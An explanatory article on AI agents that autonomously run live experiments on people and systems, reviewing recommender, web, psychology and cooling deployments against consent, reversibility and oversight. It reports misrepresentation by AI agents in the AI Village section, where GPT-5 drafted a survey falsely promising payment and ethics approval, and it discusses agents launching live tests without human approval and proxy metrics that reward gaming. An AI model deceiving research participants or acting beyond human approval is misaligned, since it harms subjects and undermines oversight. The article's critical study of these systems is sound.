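# Consent, reversibility and oversight when AI systems test interventions on people or live systems

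## What it means for an AI to test its own changes on people or live systems

In autonomous experimentation, an AI system tries to improve a product or service by proposing changes, testing them on real people or running systems, and using the results to choose what to try next, with little or no human action in between. Each change is an intervention, a deliberate attempt to alter what people experience or how a running system behaves. A trial of an intervention on real people, or on a system that people depend on, is a live test. Companies ran live tests for years before software could plan them. On some large video platforms, agents built on language models now write the changes and read the results as well.

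When an AI system tests its own changes on people or live systems, it raises old questions about consent, reversibility and oversight in experiments. The people affected may never have agreed to take part. Some effects remain after the change is undone, and a change may reach the public before any person has looked at it.

### The loop and its parts

Suppose a utility's AI manages heating for 200,000 enrolled households and proposes to lower their thermostats by 1.5 °C for two hours during the evening peak in power demand. It tries this in some of the homes, compares their consumption with that of the rest, and keeps or drops the change. Then it proposes another, perhaps a deeper cut or a later start. Unknown to the utility, the first change would make a frail resident ill in 1 household in 2,000, or about 100 households if it reached every home.

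Working systems follow a more detailed version of the same basic cycle: propose a change, try it, measure the result, keep or discard it, and propose again. *AutoRSE* (2026), an evaluation of language-model agents as recommendation engineers, has the agent begin each round with exactly eight ideas, each with a hypothesis, the evidence for it and a plan for checking it. The agent selects two or three, and a supervisor freezes the plan before anything runs. The agent then saves a point it can return to, edits the code, runs the validation, and records a diagnosis and a decision. Results from earlier rounds serve as evidence for the next eight ideas.

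On a live service, the measuring step is usually an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the current version or a changed one and compares the outcomes. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be noise very probably comes from the change. The outcome that matters is often slow to appear or hard to observe, so engineers use a proxy metric, an easily measured quantity that stands in for it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe such a loop at YouTube in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*. Their goal is long-term user satisfaction, but the model trains on an engineered reward, and they warn that a model can improve on a badly defined reward while satisfaction falls. A guardrail metric is a quantity that a change must not worsen beyond a set limit, even if it improves other metrics.

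The heating AI might measure discomfort by counting how often residents override the thermostat. A resident too ill or confused to use the thermostat would then be recorded as comfortable. A guardrail on indoor temperature would catch some of these homes, but one on complaints probably would not.

A canary stage is a first release to a small share of users or machines, which operators watch before releasing the change more widely. *AgentX* (2026) describes a multi-agent system at the Chinese video app Kuaishou in which every configuration change must go through a minimum period of limited release and goes no further if it shows signs of instability. Rollback means restoring the earlier configuration. The utility could turn its thermostats back up within minutes, but that would not help a resident already in hospital.

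### From choosing among options to inventing them

The ethical debate over online experiments on people predates AI agents. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* traces much of the criticism of platform experiments to a 2014 Facebook study, which altered users' news feeds to learn whether more positive or more negative posts would shift their moods. By February 2016, the organisers of the *Workshop on the Ethics of Online Experimentation* (2016) were describing an industry whose experiments often involved hundreds of thousands of people, with computers varying the treatment.

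Later that year Sarah Bird, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Fernando Diaz and Hanna Wallach asked, in *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), what happens when the experimenter is itself a program. They acknowledged that large experiments on users were not new, but autonomous systems for running them were. They thought the matter urgent because these systems touched infrastructure on which whole populations depend, such as transport and healthcare. They also held that some common mitigations are hard to apply to such systems. According to the project page for Microsoft's *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* (2016), which lists three of the five authors, there had been very little debate on the subject, even among scientists.

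The systems considered at the time were mainly algorithms that choose among options people had prepared. The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In the version described in *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), the algorithm chooses one arm each round and collects a reward between 0 and 1. It must divide its rounds between exploitation, taking the arm that looks best so far, and exploration, trying another arm to learn about it. The idea came from attempts to design "ethical" medical trials that would yield useful data with less harm to patients, since a bandit can shift people towards the better treatment while the trial is still running.

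When an algorithm explores, the person served in that round may get a worse result. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, treat this as a burden that future users impose on the current one, because the algorithm would pass over the option that currently looks best only to benefit those future users. *Gatekeeping Algorithms with Human Ethical Bias* (2018) lists supermarkets, airline tickets and the energy market among the places where companies already experimented with data and algorithms, so the practice extends beyond websites and the heating example is plausible.

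According to Wang and colleagues, their language-model agents read production code and write new parts for it, whereas older tools for tuning models could only select or recombine items from a "predefined menu". One of these agents queries the logs of user behaviour, forms a hypothesis (for example, that videos people share also hold viewers longer) and rewrites the reward that the recommendation model learns to maximise.

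An AI that chooses from a fixed list of options is much easier to review than one that writes its own. Suppose the heating AI were a bandit whose six arms were cuts of 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 °C, each for one hour or two. A doctor and an engineer could examine all six in an afternoon, and their approval would cover everything the algorithm could do. If an agent writes its own options, reviewers can't check them all in advance. It might concentrate the cuts on households that rarely override the thermostat, which look like the most tolerant homes but may include the frailest people.

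The builders of these systems have their own reasons to limit what the agent can do. *RecHarness* (2026) argues that agents proposing freely in an open space use resource-intensive, noisy trials on ideas that mostly fail, so it uses a bandit algorithm to choose where the agent explores next. This reduces the number of trials, but the agent still writes the change, so the reviewer's difficulty remains.

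### When the proposer is also the tester

The most obvious effect is that more experiments get run. Wang and colleagues estimate that the manual workflow produces one to ten experiments a week, while the agents produce about a hundred, with no engineering hours spent on each. People supply the initial research idea and review the metrics at the end. At Kuaishou, three *AgentX* workers turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable changes in three weeks. Many of the other 364 may never have reached users, because checks before release remove some proposals. But those that do go live can reach many people. In *A/B Agent* (2026), every round ran on 10% of real production traffic.

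Even if each test has only a small chance of causing harm or giving a false success, running more tests produces more of both. If, for illustration, one live test in a hundred seriously harms someone, five tests a week would harm someone about once every twenty weeks, and a hundred tests a week would do so about once a week. Similarly, if a useless change passes its test one time in twenty, testing a hundred useless changes would produce about five apparent successes. An agent that treats these as evidence will build its next proposals on them.

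If an AI agent will write new hypotheses after a study begins, researchers cannot describe the trials of those hypotheses when they ask volunteers to join, and reviewers have no description to assess. Requiring the agent to commit to a written plan before each trial, as *AutoRSE* does with its frozen plans, partly solves this problem, but only if somebody reads the plan or a program can check it.

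In its research on recommendation models, *AgentX* illustrates what a written commitment can catch. The agent must declare the steps by which its change is supposed to work and the signs in the training log that would confirm each one. In one round, an agent added a gate, a component that scales signals up or down, to a model, and the model's accuracy score rose by 0.0003. But the log showed the gate's output near zero throughout training, so the gate was doing nothing and the gain had some other cause. The system did not record the gain. After a one-line repair, the gate worked and the score rose by 0.0022.

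That episode also shows the risk of letting a system judge its own proposals, since it has many chances to mistake a lucky score for a discovery. *AgentX* therefore keeps language models out of some of the judging. Ordinary code extracts the scores from the training logs, because an invented figure could spread through the system's stored knowledge. Ordinary code also counts the votes on each proposal, although the "experts" who cast them are themselves agents. The engineers consider internal scores and self-reflection insufficient for deciding whether to launch a change, so they defer to the A/B result from real users. This method is sound, but it compensates for unreliable self-assessment by testing more changes on people.

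An agent can also change the measure used to judge its changes. Wang and colleagues point out that when an agent rewrites the reward, the old training score is no longer comparable, because a model that only has to predict clicks will score better than one with a harder and more worthwhile task. They use other proxies instead, and finally business metrics, which the agent's instructions list in order of importance. The guardrail in their published prompt is also an instruction, to keep a certain metric from rising by more than 1%. Such an instruction depends on the agent's compliance in a way that a limit enforced by separate software does not.

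Spotify, which sells an experimentation platform called Confidence, left bandit algorithms out of its product experiments. Its *What is a Multi-Armed Bandit?* explains that a bandit maximises one signal, while a change that raises engagement may hurt revenue or satisfaction. Even when an AI agent can track a dozen metrics, somebody has to decide how much gain in one justifies a loss in another.

### Who can be harmed

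Subjects are the people on whom someone deliberately tries an intervention, whether or not they know it. Members of a Reddit forum, for example, were subjects when they argued with AI-written comments without knowing the comments were part of a study. In the heating example, the subjects are the enrolled customers whose thermostats are turned down.

Bystanders are people affected by a test that wasn't meant to include them. For example, a utility may enroll a healthy forty-year-old customer in a test without any record that the customer's mother has moved in. She hasn't agreed to the test, and the utility can't ask for her consent until it learns that she lives there. Linnet Taylor argues in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* that regulators can no longer assume an experiment affects only "a single, visible group of people".

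A third group depends on the infrastructure under test. When the two hours end, tens of thousands of heating systems may return to full power together and create a second peak. If that overloads a local network, homes, shops and clinics that have no connected thermostat lose power too. Their occupants could hardly opt out without leaving the grid, and a test can injure them even if every subject gave full consent. This kind of dependence led Bird and colleagues to single out transport and healthcare.

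### The Belmont principles

Most discussion of what experimenters owe their subjects goes back to three principles that a US national commission set out in *The Belmont Report* in 1979. The report was a response to experiments in Nazi concentration camps and to the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from poor Black men to observe how untreated syphilis progressed.

Respect for persons means letting people make informed decisions about what happens to them, and protecting those who are less able to decide. Beneficence means doing no harm, and maximising likely benefits while minimising likely harms. Justice concerns how the burdens and benefits of research are distributed. Bird and colleagues restated these principles for users of online systems as protecting autonomy, minimising risk and distributing risk fairly. Their version is convenient, but it leaves out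 the special care owed to people with diminished autonomy, some of whom will live in the colder homes.

The Belmont Report acknowledges a conflict within beneficence, because avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, and learning it may expose someone to the risk. The utility faces this conflict because it does not know about the 1 household in 2,000, and a careless test to find out could make people ill. Adaptive methods ease the conflict when they move people quickly to the better option, but they do not remove it. *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) says such experiments must follow the same ethical rules as classic randomised ones, including informed consent and a favourable balance of risk and benefit for every option on trial, even one that the algorithm tries less and less often.

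Violations of the principle of justice are the easiest to miss when results are averaged across everyone. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) notes that some subgroups may bear a disproportionate share of the bad outcomes from exploration, and finds little research on the problem from the perspective of the people affected. Raghavan and colleagues proved that the presence of one group can make outcomes worse for another. They measured regret, the reward users would have received under the best policy minus the reward they did receive. In an example inspired by driving directions, the minority's regret stopped growing when a standard algorithm served the minority alone, but grew with the square root of the number of users when the same algorithm also served a majority. A slight variation of the example reversed the result, and no algorithm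 could achieve the better outcome in every case. They also found that the harm essentially vanishes under certain conditions. If users' data are varied enough, an algorithm that never explores on purpose does nearly as well as any other.

No such result justifies the heating test, where the same cut in temperature causes slight discomfort in most homes and illness in a few. Everyone on the network benefits a little from a lower peak, but the harm to health falls on about 100 households and will not be visible in the average.

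## Where AI systems already run such tests, and who decides

The best-documented AI systems that test their own changes on people work on recommendation feeds. Video and shopping apps already sort users into A/B tests and log what they do, so an agent needs little more than permission to use those tools. Other agents have run psychology experiments on volunteers and adjusted the cooling of commercial buildings. These systems differ in how much they let people decide what to try, when to start and stop, and whether to roll out the change to everyone.

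### YouTube's two agents

At YouTube, Wang and colleagues divide the work between two agents built on Google's Gemini models. The offline agent invents changes and screens them without exposing viewers to them, and the online agent chooses which ones to try on viewers. Both use a shared record, the Experiment Journal, of the configurations tried so far, their offline scores and any results from live traffic.

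The offline agent starts a new run every day and wakes every five minutes to propose changes, launch training jobs or score the results. It may adjust the procedure that trains the recommendation model, redesign the model's structure, or rewrite its reward. A typical proposal alters about ten lines in a file of about a thousand, roughly as many as a human engineer would change at once. Without further instruction, the agent proposed very small changes, such as a learning rate of 0.1 followed by one of 0.11, so the engineers told it to "balance exploration, exploitation, and innovation". This made the search more productive but the proposals harder to predict.

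Each day, the online agent ranks the candidates in the journal and selects the top few for live experiments. It trains each newly selected model, assigns production traffic to it, collects the results and records them in the journal. Wang and colleagues require no human approval between the engineers' initial idea and their final review of the metrics, so the agent decides which changes viewers receive during the test.

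The online agent also shuts down a candidate's experiment when the candidate drops out of the top group, which frees the traffic for another. Because this rule is based on rank, a harmless but mediocre change is soon removed, while one that raises the metrics and upsets some viewers can stay. The agent runs once a day, so a bad change could remain live for many hours before the agent reconsiders it. YouTube very probably has ordinary monitoring that would catch a serious fault sooner, but Wang and colleagues do not describe any.

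The guardrail in the published prompts, a 1% limit on one metric, appears only in the online agent's instructions for ranking candidates, not in the offline agent's task prompt. Outsiders can't tell what the limit protects, because the published version replaces the metrics' names with numbers. In the mathematical statement of the problem, the system looks for the configuration Φ that maximises the online metrics, subject to G(Φ) ≤ C, where G stands for constraints on the system and C for their limits. Wang and colleagues' example of such a constraint is training cost. Harm to a viewer is taken into account only if one of the metrics reflects it.

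The gains are small in percentage terms, but YouTube has billions of users. Wang and colleagues list seven improvements on its video watch page. The largest raised the main metric for that page by 0.21%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13% to 0.29%. None raised the metric for YouTube as a whole by more than 0.06%, and two had slightly negative estimates on that metric that could not be distinguished from zero. A new model structure on another part of the site raised the metric for that part by 1.10%.

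The engineers compared these figures with every launch on the same part of YouTube over the previous six months. On average, the agents' improvements outperformed 64% of the human-made launches on the YouTube-wide metric and 73% on the local one. This is good evidence that the agents can do the work of a competent engineer, but weaker evidence about how much the testing harms viewers, because the comparison includes only successful changes. The published results contain only nine improvements, although there were about a hundred experiments a week, so most experiments probably led to no launch. Some of those also ran on viewers.

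One of the seven improvements came from live testing alone. The online agent tuned four settings of the reward without any offline score to guide it. Within two weeks it found a combination that raised both metrics, which engineers had tried and failed to do for several months. This change also produced the 0.21% gain, the largest on the watch page. The heating AI would be doing much the same if it learned the best temperature cut by trying one cut after another on real homes.

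Cost does little to limit the number of proposals. Language model fees came to about $20,000 over six months, a small fraction of what an engineer costs. Live traffic is scarcer, so Wang and colleagues designed the online agent to reserve it for the most promising candidates. This spares viewers some bad experiments, although the aim is to save traffic.

Someone presumably decides on full release at the final human review. Wang and colleagues cover this review in half a sentence. They assign it to engineers but do not say who approves a release, what would lead to a refusal, or whether anyone has ever refused. They expect engineers to spend more of their time on guardrails and ethical constraints in future. An engineer who sees only the final metrics is badly placed to do that work, because the test has already happened.

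### Where other recommenders put people

Kuaishou's *A/B Agent* changes how the app recommends products for sale. It searches a library of past experiments, writes a new strategy with specific settings, and has other agents score it. The best-scoring strategy that meets the constraints goes to an A/B test after passing automatic rules and a review by agents and people. The human reviewers can only block a strategy that poses a risk to the system as a whole. They don't edit it or judge whether its benefits are worth having.

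After each round, the agent reads the results and adjusts or replaces the strategy, using a score that weighs gains against guardrail losses. It stops when the gains level off, the experiment budget runs out, or the guardrails allow no further attempts. In the published trial, it completed five rounds in eight days, each on 10% of production traffic with a control group of the same size.

In the agent's fifth round, the value of goods sold rose by 4.829% (interval 2.38% to 7.27%). Human experts had spent 14 days and ten rounds on the same task and reached 2.679% (interval −0.22% to 5.58%). The agent was faster, but it is less clear whether its strategy was better, because the two intervals overlap considerably. Only the experts' version clearly increased the number of orders.

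The earlier rounds are more informative about the risks to users. *A/B Agent* tracks four guardrail metrics: time spent watching, sales through live streams, and the value and number of sales across the platform. Three fell in the first round and all four fell in the second, though each fall was small enough to be chance. The largest was a 1.245% drop in live-stream sales. By the fifth round all four had risen, but those rises could also be chance. The agent found a better strategy partly by exposing a tenth of the traffic to strategies that may have been worse.

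All four guardrails protect Kuaishou's business. If customers bought things they later regretted, or spent more than they could afford, sales would rise without triggering any guardrail. A human reviewer might notice such a problem in the strategy itself, but *A/B Agent* does not let reviewers judge whether a strategy is beneficial. The paper does not name anyone who approves a release to all users.

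*AgentX*, also from Kuaishou, describes an agent that requires more human involvement than the company's other agent, which can start a test if nobody objects. The AgentX agent must get the experiment's name from a person before it can continue. It then looks for a group of users who are not already in another experiment, and it will not place a new change on top of an existing one. After the required waiting period, it begins the gradual rollout only if a person explicitly authorises it.

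*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a system that works on DASHEN, a gaming-community app owned by the Chinese company NetEase. Agents read research papers, debate proposals, write code, train models and evaluate them on recorded data. They package the promising changes for engineers, who choose which ones enter an A/B test. Changes that do well in the test go to Launch Review, where people weigh the offline evidence, the live results, the guardrails and the state of the code before deciding whether every user should get them. Although its name is short for "Auto Launch Review", the system only prepares candidates for that review.

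AutoLR also enforces its offline guardrails more strictly than YouTube's prompt can. For each protected metric *k*, ordinary code checks that

q_k × (new value − current value) ≥ −ε_k

where q_k is +1 if a higher value is better and −1 if a lower one is, and ε_k is the largest loss allowed. A candidate that fails this test on any protected metric is out, however much it gains elsewhere. The check is only as good as the list of metrics.

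The audit of AutoLR's logs found 1,586 completed offline evaluations and nine Launch Reviews with positive results from live tests. It also found that whenever a single run beat a threshold, the controller could adopt the new code as the baseline for later experiments. If that run was lucky, later changes build on it, and the record shows steady progress that may not be real. Zhang and colleagues call this danger a "KEEP ratchet", after the label for an accepted change.

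Their figures suggest how easily this could happen. They examined the logs with a reference threshold of 0.001, and the middle half of the measured score differences spanned about 0.0012 to 0.0013, so the threshold was no larger than the ordinary spread among candidates. AutoLR had an optional function that raised the threshold to allow for random variation between runs, but it was switched off. Zhang and colleagues cannot say how much of the apparent progress was noise.

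Human checks limited the damage. A change could enter a live A/B test only if an engineer chose it, and could reach every user only after a Launch Review. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider the immediate danger to be wasted trials and a misdirected search. That seems right, because a live A/B test is another chance to catch a weak candidate. But the archive does not fully link the offline candidates to the packages that went live, so nobody can reliably trace a launched change back to the runs that produced it. The published launch results also lack confidence intervals, which makes it hard for outsiders to check how well the reviewers chose.

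The developers may not keep these gates. Zhang and colleagues say they eventually want to extend the automation through live experiments and full rollout. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes a similar path for a platform that limits agents to particular decision points. During 78 days of use in three business lines, the business teams ran the A/B tests on their own systems, and the platform could only read the results. In a planned later version, the platform would own A/B testing "end-to-end".

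### An agent that promotes its own winners

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has published a design in which no person approves a successful change before it goes to all users. In *Automating the Experimentation Lifecycle with Kiro, AWS DevOps Agent, and LaunchDarkly* (2026), a team chooses a metric and a target, such as raising the share of shoppers who add an item to their cart by 10%. An agent runs on a schedule, and each time it starts a new experiment, builds on an earlier one, or waits for results.

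The agent proposes a change to the website and has a coding tool write it behind a feature flag, a switch that turns the change on or off without a new installation. An automated review checks the code. If the code fails three times, the agent stops and asks for help. Otherwise the agent merges the code, deploys it and starts an experiment on 10% of traffic, half of which sees the change. If the change wins, LaunchDarkly's feature-flag software widens exposure to 20%, 30% and 40% of traffic and then to everyone. It switches the change off if a guardrail metric worsens.

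People set the goal and can end the whole process. Otherwise the agent consults them only when something goes wrong, such as a failed deployment or an experiment without a clear winner. The published instructions require the agent to present its hypothesis before writing any code, but also to continue to the end once the team has confirmed the goal. People can therefore object to the hypothesis, but the agent does not need their approval to proceed.

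Some of the design is careful. AWS used the server's software, rather than a prompt, to limit which code the agent may alter, on the grounds that a prompt can be misinterpreted. It also reserved the error rate as a guardrail, so teams cannot make it the goal and it remains an independent sign of trouble.

However, the guardrails check only for software faults, meaning errors and, for some changes, slow pages. One change in the demonstration was called "Add to Cart Urgency Boost", which suggests an attempt to hurry shoppers. The automated review found no critical issues and recommended standard deployment. Pressure on a customer is not a software fault, so the criteria gave no grounds for a different result. If a utility used this design for heating, the guardrails would detect a thermostat that stopped responding but not a bedroom that was too cold.

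AWS describes a reference design, and a demonstration with simulated shoppers in a demo store shows that its parts work together. When the engineers deliberately caused a rise in errors, LaunchDarkly's software restored the old version within seconds. On the next attempt, the share of simulated visitors adding an item to their cart rose from 20.1% to 37.9%, but this doesn't indicate how real customers would react.

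### Experiments on volunteers

Psychology suits this kind of automation for much the same reason a shopping app does. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) notes that many psychology experiments need no laboratory. People can take part online and software can analyse their answers, so an agent can in principle run every step.

In *Closing the empirical loop*, Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) describe a system built by Explore Science, an Australian company that employs several of them. The researchers gave it three established instruments, the only ones their ethical approval allowed: a test of visual memory, a test of mentally rotating shapes, and a questionnaire on how vividly people picture things. Within that limit, the system's agents formed hypotheses, calculated how many participants they needed, wrote down their predictions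 in advance and prepared a complete study on Prolific, a platform that recruits paid volunteers.

The system could have launched the study with one more command, but the researchers checked the settings and published it by hand, a step Wehr and colleagues call "not technically necessary". A human research ethics committee had approved the work, and two experimenters monitored messages from participants throughout. The participants were well protected, but the researchers chose to launch this study manually, and another team could run the same system without that step.

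The system produced three studies but recruited only one group of 288 volunteers, of whom 277 provided usable results. The agents wrote the hypotheses for the second and third studies later and tested them on the existing data. They had calculated that the third study needed 566 people, about twice as many as they had. The work shows that an AI system can prepare and analyse an experiment on people, but the system did not use its results to choose a new trial on new volunteers.

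Computing cost about $114 per study and took about 17 hours, while payments to the volunteers came to about $4,500. At those prices, the cost of paying people limits the number of such experiments more than the cost of inventing them. Reviewing the experiments also takes effort. Experts who read the three manuscripts praised the statistics and the writing, but they found conflicting numbers of participants in one manuscript and a confusing mismatch in another between the threshold set in advance (70%) and the one applied (65%). An overseer who relied on the agents' own report could have missed both problems.

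Later systems run the full cycle. *auto-psych* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents propose and criticise models of how people think. The system also designs an experiment to test the models, launches it online and analyses the data. In three independent sequences of experiments on people, it found theories that fitted the data better than those it generated from the scientific literature. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* presents a similar cycle, in which the revised theory becomes the starting point for the next round. In such systems, the answers from one group of participants help determine what the next group experiences.

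A much looser attempt took place in the AI Village, a public project that gives language-model agents their own computers, internet access and a group chat. According to Tekofsky's *Research Robots*, the organisers asked six agents, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to design and run an experiment on human subjects. Nobody had set the tasks or obtained ethical approval. The agents decided to study how far people trust an AI's recommendations. They planned 90 experimental conditions and in-person sessions, although they had no budget, building or physical bodies.

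The plans included promises the agents could not keep. GPT-5 drafted a survey that offered payment and claimed the backing of an ethics review board, neither of which existed, but it never showed the draft to the other agents or to any participant. The organisers also worried that the main design would mislead people about money, confidentiality and ethical approval, and they sent three messages to prevent this. According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, an AI-written timeline that warns of possible inaccuracies, one organiser pointed out that the agents could not offer confidentiality because the project's records are public. The agents then removed the promise and told participants that anyone could read their answers.

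The agents had calculated that they needed 126 participants, but 39 took part. The survey asked for the last digit of each person's birth year, which was supposed to determine the version of the experiment they received. But the agents never built that step, so the survey contained no experimental condition and they had nothing to compare. The burden on each volunteer was small, perhaps a few minutes, but it was hard to justify under the Belmont principle of beneficence because the experiment could not have answered its question.

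Websites, as well as the organisers, limited the number of people involved. Social networks suspended some of the agents' accounts, and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, stopped them elsewhere. Nobody designed these obstacles to protect research subjects. They will protect fewer people as agents get better at using websites, and the AI Village models date from 2025 or earlier.

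### Cooling buildings and data centres

The closest real counterpart to the heating AI is software that controlled cooling in two commercial buildings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes these live experiments, which were published in 2022 and involved the building-management company Trane Technologies. The software used reinforcement learning, which means it learned from results which actions earned the most reward, in this case for saving energy. It recommended settings, and the buildings' existing controllers carried them out. If it could find no safe action, it handed control back to the standard program.

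The software had limits on its own actions and on future sensor readings. It could guarantee that it stayed within the first, because it chose only from permitted actions. The second were harder to guarantee, because it could only predict the readings. The heating AI would have the same difficulty. A utility can guarantee that it lowers no thermostat by more than 1.5 °C, but whether a badly insulated bedroom stays warm enough depends on the weather, the walls and the resident. Handing back control helps only if a sensor in that room reports the problem or the software predicts it.

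*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats this work as two field experiments, not a lasting deployment. It also does not count a better-known case, the cooling of Google's data centres, as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the controller may instead have used a predictive model to plan its actions. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) states that Google's reported 40% cut in cooling energy, from 2016, relied on a neural network's recommendations, and that critics later objected to the lack of peer review and reproducibility.

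More recent results are smaller. In one production data centre, a controller trained on past records rather than by trial and error on the running plant reportedly saved 14–21%. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) reports savings of 5.5% at part load and 3% at full load in a trial at a tropical facility, and describes reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as still in its early stages. On this evidence, AI control of physical plant lags well behind AI testing on recommendation feeds. One likely reason is that an operator can switch off a bad recommendation in seconds, while an overheated server room may damage equipment before the operator intervenes.

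### Who holds each decision

Developers or organisers wrote most of these accounts. Engineers at Google, Kuaishou and NetEase describe their own systems, AWS and LaunchDarkly sell the tools used in the design they describe, and Explore Science employs several of the researchers who evaluated its system. Only the account of the two cooled buildings comes from a survey of other people's work. The accounts generally give precise figures for gains and little information about refusals. The papers on YouTube, Kuaishou's A/B Agent and AutoLR report no user complaints and no cases in which a person stopped a live test. The AI Village organisers are the most open about failure, perhaps because they had no product to defend. Where the table has "not stated", the company may have a safeguard that it did not publish.

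| System | What the AI proposes | Tried on | Who starts the live test | Who can stop it | Who approves full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, Wang and colleagues | New training methods, model structures and rewards | Viewers; share of traffic not stated | The online agent | The online agent, when a candidate drops in rank; human powers not stated | Engineers review the final metrics; approver not stated |
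| Kuaishou, *A/B Agent* | Strategies for recommending products | 10% of traffic per round | The agent, unless a reviewer blocks a system-level risk | The agent, when gains level off, the budget ends or guardrails prevent more trials | Not stated |
| AutoLR, Zhang and colleagues | Changes to recommendation models | DASHEN users; share of traffic not stated | Engineers | Engineers control the A/B stage; stopping rule not stated | People at Launch Review |
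| Reference design, AWS | Changes to a website's code | Simulated shoppers; designed for real ones | The agent | LaunchDarkly's software; the team can end the process | Nobody; release is automatic after the last stage |
| Explore Science, Wehr and colleagues | Hypotheses and study settings, using fixed tasks | 288 paid volunteers | Researchers, by hand | Not stated; two experimenters monitored messages | No release; research only |
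| AI Village, Tekofsky | The whole study, including recruitment | 39 volunteers | The agents | Organisers, by sending messages | No release; research only |
| Cooling of two buildings, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* | Settings for the cooling plant | Two commercial buildings in use | The experimenters, with Trane Technologies | The software hands back control if no action is safe; human powers not stated | No lasting rollout |

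## Finding out what can be learned without a live test

Developers can learn a lot about a change before anyone experiences it. They can score it on past data, estimate its results from logs of earlier decisions, or try it on simulated users. They can also run it in shadow mode, where the new version processes real inputs and developers record its outputs without acting on them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to systems that learn by trial and error, recommends that safety-critical uses go through all the offline, simulated and shadow tests before the first live exposure, a canary stage.

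These methods matter more when an AI agent writes the proposals, because it can produce so many. But they work best on changes that resemble earlier ones, and developers build these agents to find changes that nobody has tried.

### Scoring a change on past data

Offline scoring uses records of what people did to check how well a new version of a model would have predicted it. Wu and Hsieh (2026), in *Closing the Auto-Research Loop*, describe AI agents that used such a score to improve search at the travel company Trip.com. The agents changed the model that ranks places to stay, trained it on past searches, and scored it on seven days of data not used in training.

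The score was an average of six AUCs. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a hotel the user booked, above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The agents kept and built on any change that raised the average. When a change lowered it, three language models voted on whether to repair or drop the change, and a human scientist settled disagreements.

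Wu and Hsieh say this score contributed more to the system than any of its agents, because both people and agents could check decisions against it. They say it also let the loop run without a person approving each step. The lack of approval is less worrying here than at YouTube, because the loop ran on past data and no traveller had to use the intermediate versions.

A human-designed model had already raised the average AUC by 0.00118, and the agents added a further 0.00083 in about a week. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of each gain may be luck. Past offline gains of about 0.001 had come with a rise of roughly 0.1% in the share of users who booked, so the engineers had some reason to expect a benefit. But the platform's A/B test bundled the new model with many other changes and measured only their combined effect, so Wu and Hsieh make no claim about how the agents'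 model affected real users.

Some of the agents' faulty code also raised the score, for instance by unintentionally making the model larger. A person can catch this by reading the code, but not by looking at the score, because the fault improved it.

Even with correct code, past data contains only people's reactions to what they were shown at the time. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that the company's teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent harm to a secondary metric, such as crash rates or the length of listening sessions, and that no offline evaluation had flagged the harm. This figure partly reflects selection, because a change that fails offline never reaches a live test. Even so, a change with a good offline score still has a large chance of an unwelcome side effect.

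### Estimating a new policy from logs

Logs can answer a harder question, which is what would have happened if a different policy had made the decisions. For each past decision, the log must contain the situation, the action, the outcome, and the probability with which the old policy chose that action. The standard method, inverse propensity scoring, gives more weight to actions that the new policy would choose more often. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, write the estimate as

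R(π) ≈ (1/n) × Σ [π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

where n is the number of logged decisions, xᵢ is the situation, yᵢ the action and rᵢ the reward that followed. The old policy chose that action with probability π₀, and the new one would choose it with probability π.

Suppose the utility's old software lowered the thermostat by 1.0 °C in 99% of homes and by 1.5 °C in a random 1%, and logged one evening from each of 1,000 homes. The utility wants to know what would happen if every home received the 1.5 °C cut. The new policy would choose that cut with probability 1 and the old one chose it with probability 0.01, so each home that received it has a weight of 1/0.01 = 100. Every other home has a weight of zero. If the new policy chose the 1.5 °C cut only half the time, each home that had received it would have a weight of 50.

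About ten homes therefore represent the whole thousand. If each saved 2 kWh, the estimate is 10 × 100 × 2 / 1,000 = 2 kWh per home, which is correct. But seven or thirteen homes could easily have received the deeper cut by chance, and the same formula would then give 1.4 or 2.6 kWh.

The estimate is much worse for a rare harm. The deeper cut makes someone ill in 1 household in 2,000, so the ten homes almost certainly include no cases, which makes the estimated harm zero. If there were one case, the estimate would be 100 ill households per thousand, two hundred times the true rate. Even a log of all 200,000 homes would contain only about 2,000 with the deeper cut, and perhaps one illness among them.

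If the old software never made the 1.5 °C cut, the cut's probability under the old policy is zero, and the weight for a home that received it would require dividing by zero. But the log contains no such home. Every home in the log has a weight of zero, so the formula returns zero whether the cut would save a great deal of energy or make people ill.

Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the error equals the reward the new policy would have earned from untried actions, and that more data of the same kind does not reduce it. The error is especially dangerous when the outcomes are harms. Harms count as negative rewards, so leaving them out makes an untried action look harmless. In the paper's example, rewards run from −1 to 0. Even with unlimited logs, a learning algorithm may choose a policy worth −0.7 over one worth −0.1 if at least 60% of the worse policy's choices are actions the old policy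 never took in those situations.

This is the main difficulty with changes that an AI has invented, because they have no past results. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) points out that the same gap appears when the old policy always made the same choice in a given situation. If a utility had sent every home the same setting for years, this method could not use its logs to estimate how any other setting would perform.

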